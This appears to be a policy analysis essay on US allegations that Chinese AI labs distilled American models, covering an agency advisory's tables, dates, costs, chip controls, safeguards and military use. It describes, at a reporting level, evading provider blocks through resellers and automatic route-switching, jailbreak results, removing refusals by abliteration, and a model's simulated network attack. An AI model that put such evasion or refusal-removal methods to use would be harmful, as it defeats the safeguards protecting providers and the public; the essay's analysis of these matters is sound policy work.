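| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini, 4 Nano and 5; Grok 4 | Training data for R1 and V3, including legal tasks, writing, question answering and agent functions |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 names, among them Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-oss-20b | Software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning and RL, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
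| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, and image and character creation, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Reasoning traces, RL, fine-tuning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex and 5.2 | Coding and agent functions, for Step 4 |
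| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

The agencies say the companies sent some requests directly to the providers' APIs and others through cloud companies, aggregators that remove information about the user, or transfer stations, the grey-market resellers that hide where customers are. When a provider blocked one route, the software automatically switched to another. The agencies also say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers to save money, and checked the quality of the answers in case a provider had tampered with them.

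Much of this resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported, including the prompts for reconstructing hidden reasoning. The resemblance corroborates the companies' reports only if the agencies had their own evidence. If the companies passed on their logs, the government is partly repeating their account. The agencies do add a new allegation about Google's models. In February, Google had not blamed any Chinese lab for distilling Gemini, but the agencies now list Gemini models among those that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly distilled.

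Some of the alleged conduct isn't distillation. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its own software, and even tried to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product. This may well break Anthropic's access rules, but it is using Claude to write software, not necessarily to train a model.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled the twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out after those releases, and a few came out after mid-2025.

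DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under both names, so the agencies may have meant these. The last column of the table below gives the first version released at least four weeks after each American model. Four weeks is a short time to collect data and train on it.

| American model | Public release | First DeepSeek version at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
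| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano (probably "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano") | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
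| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Later versions can therefore explain every name on the list, provided that "V3" covers everything up to V3.2, but the dates still don't match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the very end of September, too late for "mid-2025" even if that includes early August, when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared. Either DeepSeek kept distilling for months longer than the agencies say, or the list includes models that it did not use for R1 and V3. The most likely explanation is that the agencies carelessly put a list covering models up to the end of 2025 under a heading that covered only the period up to mid-2025.

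MiniMax's entry has the same fault. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro three weeks later, in November, so MiniMax could only have used Gemini 3 Pro for an update such as M2.1. StepFun's dates are consistent, since the newest models on its list came out in November and December 2025.

Moonshot's list is odd in other ways. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 different American models on it, but the list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", which is the popular name for the same model, and "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign from at least mid-2025, yet they include GPT-3, and OpenAI withdrew the original versions of GPT-3 from its API in January 2024. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5.

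GPT-oss-20b is the strangest entry. OpenAI published its weights in August 2025 under a permissive licence, so Moonshot did not need a false account or a transfer station to learn from it. The agencies define the offence as extracting "restricted proprietary" capabilities, which an open-weight model does not have.

These errors don't show that the distillation didn't happen. An analyst who copied names from intercepted files or a reseller's menu could easily list duplicates and mislabel versions but still be right about who was buying. But names and dates are almost the only details in the advisory that outsiders can check, and several are wrong, so the details they can't check deserve less trust than they normally would in an advisory signed by three agencies.

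### The $5.6 million figure

The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplies the hours of chip time in the training run by an assumed rental price:

$$2.788 \text{ million GPU-hours} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

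DeepSeek wrote in the same report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The agencies are right that nobody should read it as the full cost of developing a frontier model, but DeepSeek had already said so, and the figure misled mostly because of how other people used it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) interprets the passage as an attack on the belief, which had shaken markets, that a frontier model could be built so cheaply.

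The missing data would also have cost little to buy. At the end of 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, or less than 2% of the $5.6 million. The expense that DeepSeek might have avoided by buying answers is more important, such as paying experts to write them or running its own models long enough to produce equally good ones. The agencies do not estimate this. Their list is also of little help for the original V3, because at most three of the twelve models on it were on sale before V3 came out.

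DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 concerns reasoning in mathematics and programming, while the skills on the agencies' list are mainly legal work, writing and assistant functions. The list therefore does not flatly contradict the account, though the agencies say elsewhere that DeepSeek targeted reasoning.

### Supplement or core

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone can't establish it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, so a few billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of the total. Fine-tuning takes far less text, however. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for R1, and a few billion tokens would be enough for a set that size. "Billions" is probably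 an understatement, too. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba two days later would contain 151 billion tokens.

A better test is how a lab fares when it can get fewer American outputs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One anonymous source familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Kratsios predicted this kind of delay in April. If the source is right, the delay suggests that Z.AI was relying on American outputs for something it could not quickly replace, though the safeguards explain only part of it. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that same week, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size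 planned for GLM-5.5.

The agencies also write that "the China-based AI sector" has turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy, but at least one very large company does not fit that description. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) relays a report that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has forbidden its researchers to distill rivals' models since 2023. Semafor adds that others have surpassed ByteDance's best models. This would be expected if distillation helps, though labs fall behind for many reasons.

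Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped the Chinese sector as a whole. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence fits their description better. It shows that distillation is useful to several labs and perhaps important to some, but the agencies have not published evidence that it matters more than the other factors.

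### What Beijing knows and what it encourages

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The word "likely" applies only to the awareness, since the agencies state the extraction as fact. US intelligence analysts' standard definition of "likely" is a probability of 55% to 80%, although a cybersecurity advisory need not follow that scale.

Accusing Beijing of awareness is a weak charge, because a government can know what companies are doing without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results. When the same agencies warned in February 2024 about Volt Typhoon, a group that had broken into American infrastructure, they called the hackers state-sponsored. They did not use that term here, and The Next Web considers their caution notable. Beijing almost certainly knew of the allegations by September 2026 anyway, because the State Department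 had arranged to protest to it in April. The charge would be more serious if the agencies meant that officials had known since 2024, but they do not say when officials became aware.

CyberScoop's summary goes further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by leaders in Beijing. The best public evidence on this point comes from a later Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use, especially in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distill American models.

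That difference matters because distillation does not require an American teacher model. A manufacturer that wants a small model to inspect parts can distill one from Qwen or DeepSeek, and would be following the policy. Still, officials who promote distillation while the strongest teacher models are American must expect some developers to use the American ones.

The papers in the review show that Chinese researchers have used the output of US models to train their own. In November 2024 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with GPT-4o mini. The group then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. It warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In February 2026 researchers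 from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan reported that they had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such teams.

An April 2025 paper from Alibaba is more awkward for Beijing. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Alibaba competes with OpenAI, whose terms restrict such use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer short of computing power can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it in training many times.

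However, these papers are poor evidence of the covert campaigns. The researchers publicly named their teacher models, and 5,000 answers is less than 1% of what Anthropic says Alibaba's operators collected from Claude on an average day in spring 2026. Academic distillation of this kind is also common in the United States. The review does show that Chinese companies know how to train on the outputs of American models and have done so openly, at least on a small scale.

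TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* covers an August report on the Chinese military's use of American models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If the report is right, part of the Chinese state had first-hand experience of distillation. That makes it more plausible that officials knew about the practice in general, but it does not show that they knew what the six companies were doing.

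### Beijing's reply

China's embassy in Washington first responded by calling the White House memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and "baseless allegations", according to GMA News, and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. After the cable, the embassy described the charges as deliberate attacks on the development of China's AI industry, and it used almost the same words about the advisory in September. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory.

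China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply in July, after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and officials threatened sanctions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry denied the charge and said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also argued that the Americans were ignoring how soon Chinese models now follow the leading American ones. It seems to mean that copying would take longer, but fine-tuning on a new teacher model's answers can take weeks, so a short gap is weaker evidence against copying than the ministry implies.

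CSET points out that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that everyone does it. These positions are compatible if the ministry meant that Chinese companies distill only in legitimate ways. But a flat denial is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's paper, published more than a year earlier.

As reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's response to the advisory relied more on the defence that distillation is normal. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American firms also use, and accused Washington of smearing common practices as aggressive acts. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, and offered talks on an equal footing.

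The two governments hardly disagree about the technique itself. In July, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays a "vital role" in open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert distillation of proprietary technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Washington, like Anthropic, objects to how the companies got access, which the Commerce Ministry did not address in either statement. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* calls circumventing access controls a real distinction, but a narrower one than the American framing suggests.

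Chinese officials were less combative in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to such theft. It made no concrete commitments. This account of the Chinese response comes from a US official, and neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters. The offer would require little of Beijing for now, because distillation is not in itself illegal and no court has found that the conduct in question was theft.

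Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks and a trade truce until 10 January 2027 among the results of the first two meetings. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Reuters had described distillation as a source of friction, but the two leaders announced nothing about it there. Their main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the trade discussion "robust" but gave no specifics. Trump and Xi are due to meet again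 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

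## The view that API sales give away the American lead

American officials want the distillation to stop because they think it erodes the US lead in AI and puts dangerous models into the wrong hands. Anthropic, the White House science office and SCSP have each made parts of this case. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* is the fullest version. At its strongest, the case has five premises:

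1. A leading model's answers carry capability that was expensive to develop.
2. Buying the answers costs far less than developing the capability.
3. Chinese developers can therefore make up for some of the advanced chips that US export controls deny them.
4. The American model's safeguards do not carry over to the student.
5. The resulting models reach the Chinese military and security services, or their developers publish them for anyone to use.

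The claims about capability, cost and chips support the conclusion that the United States is losing its lead, which is true only if distillation transfers a lot of capability. A small transfer may be enough to make the models dangerous, which is the conclusion that the claims about safeguards and users support.

### What the answers are worth

Toner accepts that distillation helps Chinese labs, but doubts it is the main reason they can follow American companies so closely. She told the Senate that several other factors matter at least as much, and that Chinese AI scientists are innovative. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given distillation campaign helps.

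*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, responds by pointing to the labs' behaviour. It argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market went to great trouble to get these answers, and that doing so for no gain would be "a remarkable strategic error". That is a fair inference, but it only shows that the labs expected the answers to be worth more than they cost. Since the answers are cheap, a lab might sensibly buy them for a slight improvement.

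The gap between the two countries' best models is also weak evidence on whether API sales give away the American lead. SCSP reads this gap from a chart of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. US agencies date the distillation campaigns they have described from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them. However, earlier distillation may have gone unreported, and the gap shifts abruptly whenever either side releases a model. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing does not show what caused it.

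To measure directly how far behind Chinese labs would be without American answers, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without them. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. If it would have been nine months behind without American answers, distillation shortened the lead by one month; if sixteen, by half. Only something like the second figure would justify saying that API sales give the lead away.

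### Cheap compared with what

Anthropic says distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them. The price of the text supports this. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even if all of them were output tokens, bought at Claude Sonnet's 2025 list price of $15 per million, they would cost between $2.3 million and $6 million. Resellers charge much less than the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

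Distillation saves a follower the difference between the price of American answers and the cost of the next best training data. The pioneer's costs are the wrong comparison because a follower always pays less, even without distillation. It can read published papers, hire people who have done the work before and avoid approaches that have already failed. CNAS thinks distillation saves Chinese labs a substantial amount, since China's industry for supplying expert-written data and practice tasks is much smaller than that of the United States. The difference in size is suggestive, but Chinese labs might also buy little from outside suppliers because they produce the data themselves.

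Just Security also argues that cheap copying threatens the revenue that funds American research. US developers spend billions on computing and try to recover it through subscriptions and API fees. A rival that distills their models and publishes the result gives away something close to what they are trying to sell. This argument, too, depends on a large transfer of capability, because customers will not leave Claude for a much worse copy. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, quotes two views of the danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, thought investors would worry most about the threat to Anthropic's future profits. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook said that businesses, especially American ones, do not yet trust the cheaper Chinese models.

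### Does distillation undermine chip controls or depend on chips?

According to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites, the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China to preserve that advantage. Export controls do not stop a Chinese lab from buying Claude's answers, which give it some of what advanced chips produce without owning the chips. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Osmonbekov, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model."

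In its February announcement, Anthropic argued that distillation undermines chip controls. It also argued that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. These claims seem to conflict. If a lab can buy answers instead of chips, it is not obvious why denying it chips should matter more.

The claim that extraction needs advanced chips is doubtful if taken literally. Claude runs on the computers of Anthropic's suppliers, so the customer needs only ordinary computers to send requests and store the replies. Training a model to imitate the replies does not take much computing power either. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At that rate, training on 100 billion tokens of bought text would take about 19,000 GPU-hours, or 19 hours on 1,000 chips.

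Chips matter more after distillation, when a lab runs reinforcement learning (RL) and then serves the finished model to millions of users. CNAS therefore gives a more careful version of the argument, which is that American computers generate the data and so free scarce Chinese chips for other work, but the supply of chips still limits how much a lab can absorb and deploy.

The conditions are easier to see with a little notation. Let $C(k,d)$ be the capability a lab reaches with $k$ chips and $d$ bought answers, and let controls reduce its chips from $k_2$ to $k_1$. Distillation undermines the controls if $C(k_1,d) > C(k_1,0)$, meaning that a lab short of chips does better with the answers than without them. Chips still matter if $C(k_2,d) > C(k_1,d)$. Both can easily be true. But distillation strengthens the case for controls only if the answers also make each extra chip more valuable:

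$$C(k_2,d)-C(k_1,d) \;>\; C(k_2,0)-C(k_1,0)$$

The invented scores below show the difference.

| | Score with few chips | Score with many chips | What the controls cost the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bought answers | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Answers mostly replace chips | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| Answers make chips more productive | 60 | 80 | 20 |

A lab restricted by chip controls gains from a US model's answers whether they mostly replace chips or make chips more productive, and extra chips still help it in both cases. If the answers mostly replace chips, the controls achieve less than before, and distillation is a reason to think they are losing their value. Anthropic's conclusion follows only if the answers make chips more productive.

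There is good reason to think that answers bought through an API make chips more useful to labs near the frontier. Reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing from tasks it always fails, so a model that has first imitated a stronger one gets more out of the same number of chip-hours. Bought answers are closer to a replacement for chips when the buyer wants a small model for one job and can stop after imitation, so chip controls do little to restrain that buyer.

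The Chinese labs may also have advanced chips that US export controls prohibit. Just Security reports that a senior US official said DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kratsios has alleged Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300s. Anthropic itself cites both loopholes in the export controls and distillation as reasons Chinese labs have stayed close. The more of these chips the labs obtained, the less of their progress has to be explained by distillation.

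### What happens to the safeguards

American providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that block requests or answers the model itself might let through. A distiller buys only the model's text, so it never receives the classifiers, and the student model it trains on that text learns to refuse only if the text contains refusals.

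Small experiments suggest that imitation can weaken the safeguards a model already has, as well as fail to pass on new ones. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained a Llama model on answers from Meditron, a medical model, and tested the models with 50 harmful medical prompts. The original Llama model gave unsafe answers to 23 prompts, Meditron to 33 and the newly trained student to 43. Copying Meditron faithfully might have raised the student's total by ten, so something else must account for the other ten.

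One possible cause is the further training itself. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of models more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training a model to follow instructions can evidently make it less likely to refuse harmful ones. If so, training on answers written by people would probably do similar damage, and the developer would have to repair it in either case.

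A student can also pick up its teacher's caution, or lack of it. *Imprinting* (2026) trained the same small models on answers from two versions of Qwen3-32B, one of which had been made more accepting of harm. Students of that version were still less inclined to avoid harm after a standard round of safety training. By the same logic, Claude's answers might make a student somewhat more careful than a laxer teacher's would.

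Government tests show that several accused developers' models have weak safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) found that the safeguards on DeepSeek's V4 Pro were still brittle. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive hacking tasks and its safeguards did not stop it. That test does not fairly compare Kimi K3's safeguards with those of American models, because the testers had switched off the American models' external protections to measure their full abilities.

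These tests cannot separate the effect of distillation from the developer's own choices, but results for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 suggest that those choices matter a great deal. US agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) nevertheless found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. However, it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models.

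Chinese developers can also restrict their models. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive questions and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. Some of that difference may come from the Chinese text in its training data. But Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers, which suggests deliberate effort. A lab that can train a model to avoid questions about dissidents can use the same approach for questions about pathogens.

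Distillation does not automatically transfer a model's safeguards, but a distilled model need not be unsafe. Safeguards also matter least for the users who worry American officials most. An army or a competent criminal group with a model's weights could remove its refusals, for instance by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress them. They could do this even to a carefully trained open-weight model, including an American one. Good safeguards mainly stop people who use a model through an app or lack the skill to modify it.

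### Who ends up with the models

The evidence of state use is strongest for DeepSeek. Just Security reports that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization, has found dozens of People's Liberation Army (PLA) contracts for systems based on DeepSeek's models. According to CNAS, PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a DeepSeek-powered system. US officials also say that DeepSeek has willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, but procurement records alone can't establish the company's intentions.

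SCSP reports documented state use and research for both Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. This difference matters for sanctions because a law aimed at military suppliers should require evidence about the particular supplier. Just Security relies partly on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology. The policy makes transfers from any Chinese lab more likely, but doesn't show that MiniMax or Moonshot made one.

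A military hardly needs a tie to the developer to use an open-weight model. A PLA contractor can download Kimi as easily as anyone else can. According to a Center for Strategic and International Studies report cited in Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Russian military developers are adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for use in Ukraine. They run the models on isolated systems for jobs such as processing intelligence, and no provider can monitor or cut off that use.

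These deployments show that armed forces use the accused companies' models, but not that they do so because of capability distilled from Claude or GPT. If the PLA would have bought a DeepSeek system anyway, distillation contributed only whatever it added to that system's performance. API sales would be to blame for the whole deployment only if DeepSeek's model would have been too poor to use without training on American models' outputs.

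### Where a small transfer is enough

Some military researchers have distilled American models themselves rather than relying on commercial labs. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe training military systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that distillation appeals to the researchers because it lets them build small, specialised models that run locally, without the computing resources that a frontier model requires.

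*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, describes several such projects. Members of a PLA unit, possibly in the Rocket Force, distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarize computer code. They found no significant difference between a distilled model's summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. In another project, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and trained a model on the results.

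Here the argument requires only that American answers make one military tool work, not that they close the gap between the two countries' best models. But such modest transfers are also the easiest to replace. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Chinese developers now publish far stronger models that could teach the same skill. Cheung reports that most distillation research for public security already seems to use Chinese models as teachers, including a state-owned company's work to fit surveillance models into street cameras. He calls the role of Western models in China's AI ecosystem important but not decisive.

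A small gain can matter more when it takes a model past a threshold. The British and American testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker with the weights can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten is

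$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Real networks would be harder to attack, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, going from almost no successes to one in ten attempts would be a serious gain for an attacker, though it would barely change an average over 50 benchmarks.

The Decoder suggests that distillation contributed little to K3's hacking ability, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests and so keep the answers out of a distiller's data. This could explain why K3 looks close to American models on general benchmarks but scored only 32% on a test of developing exploits, where the leading American models averaged 76%. The choice of benchmarks could also explain the difference. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was roughly level with American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report but weaker on several others,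 including a non-public programming test that no classifier would block. Distillation could also have helped K3 indirectly, since a model that learns to find and fix bugs from thousands of harmless programming answers has learned part of what it needs to exploit those bugs.

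## The view that distillation is an ordinary and replaceable source of data

The argument that API sales give away the American lead assumes that Chinese labs could not easily get equally good training data elsewhere. Two Americans who toured the labs in 2026 doubt that assumption. Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital thinks answers from American models fill a gap in China's data supply that Chinese companies could fill themselves. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, also thinks distillation matters less than its critics say, and worries that American rules against it would mainly hurt Americans.

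### Why some labs are short of data

Xu (2026), in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, sorts Chinese developers into two groups. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun are independent companies with little data of their own. The labs in the second group belong to large technology companies: Qwen to Alibaba, MiMo to Xiaomi, Seed to ByteDance and Hunyuan to Tencent. They can train on data from the parent company's other businesses, much as Google can use YouTube for Gemini.

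An American lab that lacks data can buy it. Vendors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay software engineers, consultants and other professionals to produce and check training data, which they sell for millions of dollars. Xu's post on the blog Interconnected reports that China has no full-fledged industry like this. One Chinese team said it had tried local vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the trouble. Xu accepts that China has a data advantage in manufacturing and supply chains, but not in the general knowledge and office work that frontier models need. Many people assume it has a general advantage because of its large population and supposedly weak privacy rules.

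On this view, distillation is a shortcut to reasoning traces, and independent labs use it out of desperation and perhaps some laziness. If American companies blocked it permanently, demand would create a Chinese data industry, since the business has low margins and is easy to enter. Xu expects a "temporary setback" for labs that rely on distillation and little effect on labs inside large companies.

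### Alibaba did it too

In a post on 16 June 2026, Xu allowed that the large companies' labs might also be distilling, but reasoned that Anthropic would have named them publicly if it had caught them. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June, which became public on 24 June, according to RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026). Its public silence was therefore misleading when Xu relied on it. The letter attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than Anthropic had attributed to the three independents together. In September Anthropic also accused Xiaomi, bringing the accused to at least two of Xu's four large-company labs. A third, ByteDance's, reportedly forbids distilling rivals' models.

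Xu's list of independents has held up better. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse all five, including StepFun and Z.AI, which neither Anthropic nor the State Department had named by June. But the five are also among the best-known independent labs in China, so this is only modest support for the theory.

Alibaba might want Claude's answers despite owning so much data because records of what people buy do not teach a model to repair software over dozens of steps. Anthropic says Alibaba's operators targeted software engineering and long tasks. AsiaOne reports that Alibaba's researchers had also turned to GPT-4 for text in languages other than Chinese.

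Xu's basic explanation, that labs distill to get data they lack, therefore still holds, and it applies to Alibaba too. The mistake is to assume that a company with a lot of data has the right data. Losing access to Claude could also hurt Alibaba, though it has more money than the independents to spend on a replacement. Alibaba's request volume does not prove that it depends on Claude more than Moonshot does, because a richer company can pay for more requests.

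### What could replace the answers

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes American labs as distilling from humans, because they pay experts through vendors to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs then distill from the American models. The author thinks China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, and suspects Chinese labs use models instead because people are slower and far more expensive.

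Data written by human experts costs far more than data generated by a model. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told Shao that people who write data on law, healthcare and finance charge hundreds of dollars an hour. The table below roughly estimates the cost of 800,000 correct worked solutions, about the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a correct solution costs $c/p$ on average. The wages and success rates are invented. An expert is assumed to take an hour per solution, and a model to write 10,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens for the American model and $2 for the lab's own.

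| Who writes the solutions | Cost of one correct solution | Cost of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| American experts at $200 an hour | $200 | $160 million |
| Chinese experts at $30 an hour | $30 | $24 million |
| American model, right 60% of the time | $0.25 | $200,000 |
| Lab's own model, right 25% of the time | $0.08 | $64,000 |
| Lab's own model, right once in 1,000 attempts | $20 | $16 million |

Even at Chinese wages, experts would cost more than 100 times as much as the American model. But a lab does not need people to write the whole set, because its own model can write the easier part. With these numbers, the lab's own model is cheaper than the American one on any task it solves more than 8% of the time. The Zyphra developer describes sampling many answers, keeping the correct ones, training on them and repeating. RL can even start without worked examples, as R1-Zero showed.

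Experts are most useful on tasks the model almost never solves. A lab could buy 10,000 solutions to such problems for $2 million at the American rate, train on them, and switch to RL once the model sometimes succeeded. The Zyphra developer says getting those first successes is rarely what holds RL back. Labs have more trouble building varied practice tasks and scoring attempts reliably, and they have to do both themselves whether or not they distill.

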